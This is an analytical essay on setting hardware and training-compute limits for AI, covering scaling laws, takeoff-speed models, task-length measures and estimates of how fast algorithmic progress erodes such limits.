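Neither side has much direct evidence, and Byrnes says the post does not defend his claims about language models and training compute. The matter would be hard to settle before somebody builds such an AI. For a hardware limit, the disagreement matters mainly because it affects how much warning governments would get. If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous systems will need large clusters, and governments could start with a fairly high limit and lower it as algorithms improve. If Byrnes is right, people already have the necessary hardware at home,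 and the limit would have to be low before there was any visible reason for it.

### What happened after the early guesses

Cogliati wrote in 2023 that the computing behind LaMDA "probably needs to be considered dangerous right now", one of the few guesses that events have tested. GPT-4 used more than 30 times LaMDA's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 800 times LaMDA's total. There has been no takeoff, even though architecture and training methods have also improved greatly.

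Like the Cray-1's record, this is evidence, but only about algorithms that people have tried. Suppose that in 2023 you thought there was a 50% chance that LaMDA-scale computing was dangerous, meaning that it had a 30% chance each year of leading to a takeoff. If it was dangerous, the chance of three years without a takeoff was about 34%. If you expected no takeoff otherwise, your 50% should fall to about 26% after those three years. The probability of Byrnes's theory falls much less, because he expects nothing dramatic until somebody finds the right algorithm.

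Cogliati cautions that the record is subject to survivorship bias. If a takeoff kills everybody, only people in worlds where it didn't happen can look back. They would see three quiet years however dangerous the hardware was, so on this reasoning those years should not change your 50% estimate at all.

The caveat applies only to a takeoff that leaves no survivors. A slower takeoff, or one that people managed to stop, would have left survivors who knew about it, so the absence of such cases is still some evidence. If we took the same reasoning to its limit, we could never learn that a suspected threat to all human life was harmless, however long we lived with it. The caveat is a good reason to give the years without a takeoff less weight, but probably not to ignore them.

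Another early guess, from *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), was that a model with 10 to 100 trillion parameters might well be enough, on the optimistic assumption that scale is all an AGI needs. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed below that range. Most of them use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, at about two FLOP per parameter used.

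| Open-weight model | Parameters | Used per token | Memory for parameters | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | About 60 GB | 10 billion |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | About 670 GB | 74 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | About 600 GB | 64 billion |

DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.5 teraFLOP/s to generate 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Watson had more than 50 times that computing speed and enough memory for about 26 copies of the model. So Cogliati was right that a machine like Watson could run a very capable AI, though his argument about training was wrong.

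Memory is a much tighter constraint than speed. A Raspberry Pi 4B is in theory fast enough to produce a token from gpt-oss-120b in under a second, but its 4 GiB of memory can hold only a small part of the model. An RTX 4090 is fast enough for all three models but doesn't have enough memory for any of them. A government that wanted to stop people from running models like these would therefore do better to limit fast memory than FLOP/s. To exclude even the smallest of the three, it would have to set the limit below 60 GB, which is less than many desktop computers have.

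## How capability depends on compute when algorithms stay the same

Existing models show what past amounts of training compute have produced. To set a training limit, a government also needs to know what ten or a thousand times more compute would produce. Better algorithms complicate the answer, so it helps to assume first that algorithms stay the same and only compute changes.

Researchers usually ask first how much a larger training run reduces a model's prediction error, and then what a model with a lower error can do. They can predict the error well, but nobody has a reliable way to predict a model's abilities from it.

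### From compute to prediction error

Developers train a language model to predict the next token of a text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 1.93, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14.5%.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known scaling law for this loss in 2022. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use it in this form:

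L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. The other two terms are the error added by the model's limited size and the limited amount of text. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* gives the exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. A developer with ten times more compute gets the lowest loss by making the model about 2.8 times larger and using 3.5 times more text. Both error terms then shrink by the same factor:

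10^(−0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28)) ≈ 0.70

So a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above E. With Hoffmann's constants, a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about what his team used to train Chinchilla, gives a loss of 1.93 if the developer divides the compute well. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss to 1.86 and raises the typical probability of the correct token from 14.5% to 15.6%. Even unlimited compute would raise it only to 18.5%, at least for models of this kind, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write.

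### From prediction error to abilities

We can't tell from these numbers whether the larger model is slightly better or much better, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model that has learned to solve difficult equations may have almost the same loss as one that hasn't, since few texts contain difficult equations.

The formula also leaves out the quality of the text. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's post about his work with Besiroglu, suspected that AI companies had already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. If they add text that has little to do with science, the average loss might keep falling without the model getting better at science.

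Researchers can also predict test scores directly, without first predicting the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law relates the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. The result challenges a common view that such predictions are unreliable.

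This is encouraging, but a safety limit would need a similar law for dangerous abilities. Somebody would have to design a test of those abilities that small, safe models already make measurable progress on. High test scores can also be misleading. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

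### Text that an expert cannot tell from a human's

Barnett and Besiroglu tried to give the loss a practical meaning. They assumed that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human's, the model must be at least as competent as the human, because otherwise the expert could identify it by its mistakes.

K-performance is the average number of tokens a judge has to read to be reasonably sure whether a model or a person wrote them. For a chess program, we can count moves instead. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell the program's play from another grandmaster's, the program would probably play about as well as a grandmaster, since few games last that long.

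To connect this with the loss, imagine an ideal judge who begins undecided and knows exactly how likely the model and human writers are to produce each token. The error above E is the average amount of evidence that each token gives this judge. So halving that error doubles the time a model can survive such a test, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also explains. Real people miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor, S. For a judge who wants to be 90% sure, the result is approximately:

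k ≈ 1.76 × S ÷ (L − E)

The length grows very slowly with compute. Doubling the length takes about 90 times as much compute, and making it ten times longer takes more than 3 million times as much.

Epoch AI puts a typical scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, and its median guess for S is 53. With these values and 2022 algorithms, training a model to write papers that experts could not reliably tell from human ones would take roughly 2 × 10^31 FLOP. But the guess for S comes from an internal poll, which put the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. Training would take about 10^36 FLOP if S is 10, but only 3 × 10^26 if S is 290, which is less than Grok 4's estimated training compute.

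An experiment could measure S fairly cheaply. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a model wrote it. Volunteers would be rewarded for being quick and well calibrated. If the experiment showed that S was between 40 and 80, the uncertainty due to S would shrink from more than nine orders of magnitude to about two. Researchers would still have to decide what length of text matters, and whether a law fitted to internet text holds for science and much larger models.

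Barnett concluded that 10^40 FLOP is a reasonable hard upper bound on the compute needed to train transformative AI, with a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. He thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he hoped it could lead to something better.

*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. It is conditional because it assumes the scaling law will continue to hold, and it is an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a human. A Go program, for example, can play brilliantly in a way that no human would. Epoch AI therefore shifts its estimates downward, such as from 10^39 FLOP to 10^35, but the size of this correction is a judgement.

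The bound helps very little in choosing a cautious limit. It is 16 orders of magnitude above the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, and it gives no reason to think that anything below it is safe.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses compute to estimate how fast AI would improve as it approached human level. It measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that the automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

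The period he describes ends at roughly human level, where takeoff in the usual sense begins. He treats the step from AGI to superintelligence separately and expects it to take less than a year unless people deliberately slow down.

He begins with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, one FLOP counts as ten. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is 10^36 FLOP, which is within the range of Cotra's biological anchors.

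He then guesses that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs 10^32 FLOP, or 10,000 times less. He calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap, and thinks that anything from about 10 to 100 million is plausible. The evidence is indirect:

| Evidence | Davidson's reasoning | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 took about 300 times more training compute, and two more steps of that size might cross the gap | About 10^5 |
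| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times larger might need 100 times more training compute | About 10^2 |
| Length of tasks | Learning month-long tasks might take 10^5 times more compute than learning ten-second tasks | More than 10^5 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | AI that can take over part of a job without much reorganisation may be almost able to do all of it | Smaller than otherwise |

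The brain estimate extends a small correlation, about 5 IQ points for a 10% larger brain, to sizes far beyond any human brain. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, although AI may be much better at some tasks than others. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, without getting close to automating the rest.

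The effective compute in the largest training run grows when developers spend more, chips give more FLOP per dollar, or algorithms improve. Davidson estimates that human effort alone would increase it about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers could no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that they use for a single run. At these rates, developers would take about eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap.

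AI can also do some of the research itself. If it automates half of the tasks in chip research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles total output. AI may also do far more of its half than people did, but the human half still limits the total, and Davidson's best guess is that output could rise at most eightfold. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³.

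This creates a feedback loop. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, and a larger economy gives developers more to spend. The next training run therefore uses more effective compute, and the resulting AI automates more tasks. In a detailed simulation using Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it.

Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, he kept a median of about three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

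For a training limit, the gap may matter more than these dates. If AI could do 20% of tasks and algorithms then stopped improving, Davidson's best guess implies that training runs could grow several thousandfold before anyone reached AGI. At the low end of his range, a tenfold increase would be enough. A government that relied on the best guess would therefore be taking a large risk.

### What the takeoff time depends on

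Davidson found that the compute needed for AGI affects takeoff time more than any other input. When he lowered the median estimate for that compute from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. The gap cannot be larger than the remaining distance to AGI, and developers can cross a small gap just by using more of the world's chips.

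The size of the gap is the next most important input. If the compute needed for AGI stays fixed, a larger gap lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and starts helping with research. The gap is followed in importance by the efficiency lost when many researchers work at once and the returns to software research. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can try other values.

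*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives five reasons to expect later dates than Davidson does. AI-written text and copyright lawsuits could reduce the supply of good training data, and more compute might not teach 2020-style models to reason abstractly. Automation might add less to economic growth than Davidson expects, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could delay chipmaking by 20 months. Finally, competing companies duplicate each other's research, and the reviewer found that assuming more duplication moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2045.

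Davidson thought the review made many good points. In the exchange that followed, the reviewer agreed that investment can rise even if the economy doesn't grow, because companies can spend a larger share of its output on AI. The reviewer also agreed that new talent can partly make up for duplicated work. A commenter added that giving every researcher an assistant that doubles their speed shouldn't lead to the same duplication as hiring twice as many researchers.

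Davidson acknowledges that AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, so it seems odd that it would cross the range for most valuable work in less than ten years. He suggests that investment in game programs grew more slowly, that AI did not speed up their development, and that the relevant range is between paid professionals, not between beginners and champions. But he accepts that the gap might be at the high end of his estimates.

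The model assumes smooth progress, so it is of little use to someone who expects a new kind of algorithm, as Byrnes does. Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. He also added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of such jumps. Epoch AI has since built another takeoff model, GATE. Greenblatt, who reviewed it, thought it better represented how companies would earn money from automation and invest it in chip factories, but modeling the economics better would not tell us the size of the gap.

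### How compute affects the length of tasks AI can do

Researchers now have a more direct measure of ability than Davidson had in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. On software tasks, new models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute grew and algorithms improved.

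To isolate the effect of compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. The researchers measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks and inferred the others from benchmark scores. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, they found roughly this relationship:

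time horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.454

The table combines this with the scaling law. All three results are calculations that assume fixed algorithms.

| Increase in training compute | Remaining share of the error above E | Length of text needed to detect the model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 1.4 times longer | 2.8 times longer |
| 100 times | 49% | 2 times longer | 8 times longer |
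| 1,000 times | 35% | 2.9 times longer | 23 times longer |
| 10,000 times | 24% | 4.1 times longer | 65 times longer |

A modest fall in the loss can therefore go with a large gain in what a model can do. But the 65-fold increase in task length in the last row would take a model only from one-hour tasks to tasks of about a week and a half of full-time work. Many jobs involve projects that last months, so Davidson's gap of 10,000 times more compute may not be enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them with fixed algorithms.

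The evidence for the exponent is fairly thin. It comes from two families of models, neither trained to reason at length, and the curve seems to flatten slightly for the largest models. The fit improved when Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for some models having too little training text for their size, but they still did not consider it decisive.

They also asked what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Developers need compute to test new algorithms, so a slowdown would affect algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. If the model includes human researchers as a separate input, the reduction is about 45% instead of 50%.

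They applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than they otherwise would. If the returns to compute are already diminishing, the delays would be longer.

In this model, exponential growth in time horizons would eventually end if governments stopped compute from growing. But this conclusion assumes that experimental compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement on fixed hardware.

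Recent progress is hard to explain if the length of tasks AI can complete scales with effective compute to the power of 0.454. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time for task length since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at roughly four months. Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase each year, which at this exponent would require effective compute to grow about 100-fold a year.

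Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows only four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms would have to improve more than 20-fold a year, compared with the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from earlier data. It seems more likely that the exponent derived from Llama and Qwen models doesn't fit newer models, or that time horizons now depend heavily on something other than training compute. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

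### Longer thinking in place of larger training runs

Part of the explanation may be the compute that models use while answering. Since OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write out many steps before answering. On difficult problems, these models tend to do better when they can write more.

Davidson had already allowed for this kind of improvement. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson estimated that longer thinking could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Longer thinking should help most when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a computer program that can be tested.

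Training compute has become a less reliable guide to how capable a new model is. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have put more of its effort into post-training a smaller model. The example shows that a developer can gain capability by changing the method, without a larger total training run. This is consistent with the scaling laws, which describe what happens when the method stays the same.

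### What a training limit would hold down

If algorithms and data quality stayed the same, a limit on training compute would keep the prediction error of new models from falling below a certain level. It would also stop developers from extending time horizons through larger training runs. Whitfill and colleagues' exponent implies that raising the limit from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to Aguirre's 10^27 would make time horizons about 23 times longer, for example from ten minutes to nearly four hours. This suggests how much the two proposals might differ in practice, though nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous.

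The training limit would not stop people from running models for longer on each problem. If the extra running time can replace one to three orders of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, could perform like one trained with 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP and run without the extra time. The top of that range is Aguirre's limit. Today's reasoning models already get some of this benefit, so the remaining gain is probably smaller. Even so, a government shouldn't treat a training limit as an equally firm limit on what AI can do.

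It would not restrict the number of copies either. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored, could in theory generate about 100,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 at half their 16-bit speed. That is enough for more than 5,000 conversations at 20 tokens per second each, although reading parameters from memory would reduce the number in practice.

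## How better algorithms lower the hardware needed

A fixed training limit loses part of its safety margin every time algorithms improve. A hundredfold margin, for example, would be gone after seven doublings of algorithmic efficiency, which together cut the compute needed by a factor of 128.

Recent estimates of the doubling time for language models range from two months to a year and a half, so the margin of seven doublings in this example might last anywhere from just over a year to more than ten years.

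### Measuring the rate

The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers fitted a formula relating a model's performance to its number of parameters, amount of training text and release date. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 each year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate leaves out post-training, and its data end before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which collects the published estimates, gives a much wider interval for the yearly factor, from 1.5 to 64, based on updated data.

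Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability with tests instead. A single test is of little use over many years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. So they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, using a formula that gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

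Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models took several of the same tests, the formula can put old and new models on one scale. The researchers used this scale to estimate how much less compute later models needed for the same capability. Their main estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Two other ways of analysing the data gave factors of about 10 and 20. The method simplifies capability to a single number. Several Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images.

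The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of ten common tests. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. The average fall was about 60-fold a year when Scher used personal judgement to give some levels more weight.

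The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter objected that such scattered results made the method unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high figures, but withdrew that claim after Scher left them out and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Scher agreed that developers may increasingly be tuning their models to common tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Overall, Scher expects 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200.

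### Why the estimates disagree

Catch-up can be fast because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. The 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT.

Catch-up rates are therefore a doubtful guide to how fast the dangerous threshold falls. Developers can't distil a dangerous AI until someone has trained one. Distillation might bring small models up to the level of the best existing model, but there is no obvious reason it would take them far beyond that. A rate of 60 times a year may instead show how quickly a dangerous capability would spread once someone had built the first system with it.

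Developers also differ in skill. The formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that they all have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, or a factor of about 1.1 a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allowed for these differences in a study of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 by separating the progress that all developers shared from each developer's own advantage. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 times a year. But the smallest training run by a major developer that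 reached a fixed, rather low score shrank 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold, or about 90 times a year. The same data therefore give a yearly rate of 3.5 for typical improvement and 90 for the most efficient model that anyone has made. A government that wants to keep everyone below the dangerous threshold has to worry about the most efficient model.

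Better training text may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the language model DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data.

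Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections. They used one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and up to 10^19 FLOP. The newest text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is much slower than the other estimates, but the tests were easy and the models were tiny. Patel and Han point out that many inventions were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

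Most estimates also miss much of post-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some maths and science tests as they would have from 10 times more training compute, though they cost more to run. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the one that combined 38 tests, gave a best guess of 10-fold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency across all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He cautioned that his guess could easily change.

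Later research has not settled on a faster rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the 8.4-month halving time and a similar estimate of nine months for image classifiers.

### How quickly a limit weakens

The table shows what different rates would do to a fixed limit if they continued. The last three columns are calculations.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Time to halve | Loss of margin over 5 years | How often the limit must fall tenfold |
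|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 18 months | 10 times | Every 5 years |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 7.6 months | 240 times | Every 25 months |
| 38 tests combined | 6 times | 4.6 months | 7,800 times | Every 15 months |
| Catch-up, median | 16 times | 3 months | 1 million times | Every 10 months |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 2 months | 780 million times | Every 7 months |

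If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, a government that began with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years to keep the same margin. That is below the level at which monitoring would start under MIRI's agreement. If the factor were 6, the limit would have to fall to 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

If algorithms became 60 times more efficient each year, the compute limit would have to fall to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP after five years, which one H100 can do in a little over a second. Nobody could enforce such a limit. But it is also hard to believe that anyone will learn to train a powerful language model in a second, so progress at that rate would have to slow down well before the five years had passed.

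A government could also keep the limit fixed between reviews and build the expected progress into the original margin. With a review every two years, the margin would need an extra factor of 9 if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, 36 if the yearly factor is 6, and 3,600 if it is 60. With a review every five years, not knowing whether the yearly factor is 3 or 60 would alone change the required margin by a factor of 3.2 million. That is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, more than half of Cogliati's 12.

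*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if algorithms keep improving, one consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year does about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Suppose training a dangerous AI would take 10^26 FLOP today. If better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 3 each year, a year of computing on the card would be enough after about ten years of progress. At a factor of 6 a year, this would take about six years of progress, compared with two and a half at 60 and 23 at 1.57.

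Better algorithms also weaken limits on the hardware that runs an AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an estimate that the algorithms for running open models become about 3 times more efficient each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The post attributes most of this gain to distillation, and says the rate is similar to the usual figure for training only by coincidence.

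### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

All of these calculations assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this is wrong while investigating which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

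Researchers trained small transformers with and without certain improvements, such as newer ways of normalising the signals inside the network. Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than two. The researchers also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that developers used for language before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

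They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The error above the irreducible minimum fell with compute, C, roughly as follows:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows about 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, its advantage was already about 77-fold.

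Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. At that scale, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training text cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined factor is about 3,360, still short of 22,000 but much closer than the small experiments were. At 10^16 FLOP, the combined factor might be only 20.

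The extrapolation is very long, because the largest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at large scale at only 10 to 50 times. The 2024 study found negligible changes in the exponents, although it relied on published results for very different models rather than controlled experiments. Size cannot explain all the improvement either, because, as Epoch AI notes, models have recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute.

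If the finding is right, a limit on the size of training runs would weaken more slowly than is usually estimated. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses numbers from an earlier version of the study to compare two scenarios for 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With every training run held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain would have come from the one-time switch to transformers.

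*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a permanent limit on compute would eventually stop progress, however good the algorithms became.

But MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach's team used, so developers would keep most of the advantage that transformers have at large scale. The limit would mainly restrict what they could gain from later inventions. If somebody found an algorithm whose advantage over the transformer grew with scale as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, its efficiency gain would be about seven times larger under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP than under MIRI's.

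Progress at small scale may also have been slow partly because researchers were focused on larger runs. The largest training runs were growing so quickly that companies had good reason to prefer methods that worked well at the next size up. Under a lasting hardware limit, they would look for whatever works best just below it. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training text helps small runs but becomes harmful with enough compute. Past progress at the frontier would understate the value of such a method under a limit.

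### Finding an algorithm and copying one

A limit on compute makes some algorithms harder to discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that becomes very valuable in large training runs may look unremarkable in small ones, so researchers might discard it. Such an invention is hard to miss in large runs. In Forethought's example, if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might then be 100 times more efficient than an LSTM.

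Copying a known algorithm takes much less compute than finding one, because someone else has already run the failed experiments. Developers also still have a lot to copy. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. If the least efficient developer learned everything the most efficient one knew, its compute needs could fall as much in a few weeks as they would in almost four years of efficiency improving threefold each year.

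A ban on new research would not prevent this. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, developers could keep using algorithms that existed before it came into force, and some of those are company secrets that could leak. However, part of the 61-fold difference may come from text written by larger models, and a developer cannot copy that advantage without access to such a model.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a model of any given ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

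Large developers therefore tend to reach a new capability first, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. The delay gives governments and the leading developers time to discover dangers and prepare defences, though defence may not always be possible. For example, an AI that predicts protein structures very well might still fail to find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker AI.

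A hardware limit would remove part of this warning, because it would stop the largest developers from moving ahead while smaller ones caught up to the limit. If better algorithms then brought the dangerous threshold below the limit, many projects could cross it at about the same time, with no larger developer ahead of them to find the danger first. A government could reduce this risk by letting one closely supervised project work above the general limit, but that project might itself create the dangerous AI.

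### What a ban on research could slow

Forethought argues that if most gains depend on large training runs, restrictions on algorithm research are less necessary under a strict hardware limit than MIRI believes. Without such a limit, the restrictions would also be less effective, because growing compute would keep making new algorithms easier to notice. Forethought admits that the argument could fail because future inventions may not resemble past ones, and because nobody has established whether the gains from reasoning training depend on scale, though Forethought thinks they probably do.

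Even a partly successful ban could help a great deal. Suppose it doubled the time it takes for the compute requirement to halve. If the requirement would otherwise fall by a factor of 3 each year, a hardware limit's safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 16 over five years instead of 240. If the requirement would otherwise fall by a factor of 60 each year, the margin would shrink by a factor of about 28,000 instead of 780 million, which is still far too much for a fixed limit. No government has tried a ban on this scale, so there is no direct evidence of how much one would slow progress.

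Inspectors who monitor chips could prevent large experiments, but much useful research needs little hardware. Each of the biggest training runs in Patel and Han's study would take less than three hours on one H100 at full speed. Gundlach's team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. People or AI systems doing research could test new ways of filtering text on similar hardware. The gains from better filtering are limited, though, because most of the newer text collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same archive of web pages.

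Small experiments might also lead to another advance like the transformer. Gundlach's team measured the difference between the two curves using networks thousands of times smaller than modern language models. A secret research group could search for an algorithm with an even steeper curve in the same way. It could not be sure that the advantage would persist in larger runs, but it would know which algorithm to try if it ever got access to a large cluster.

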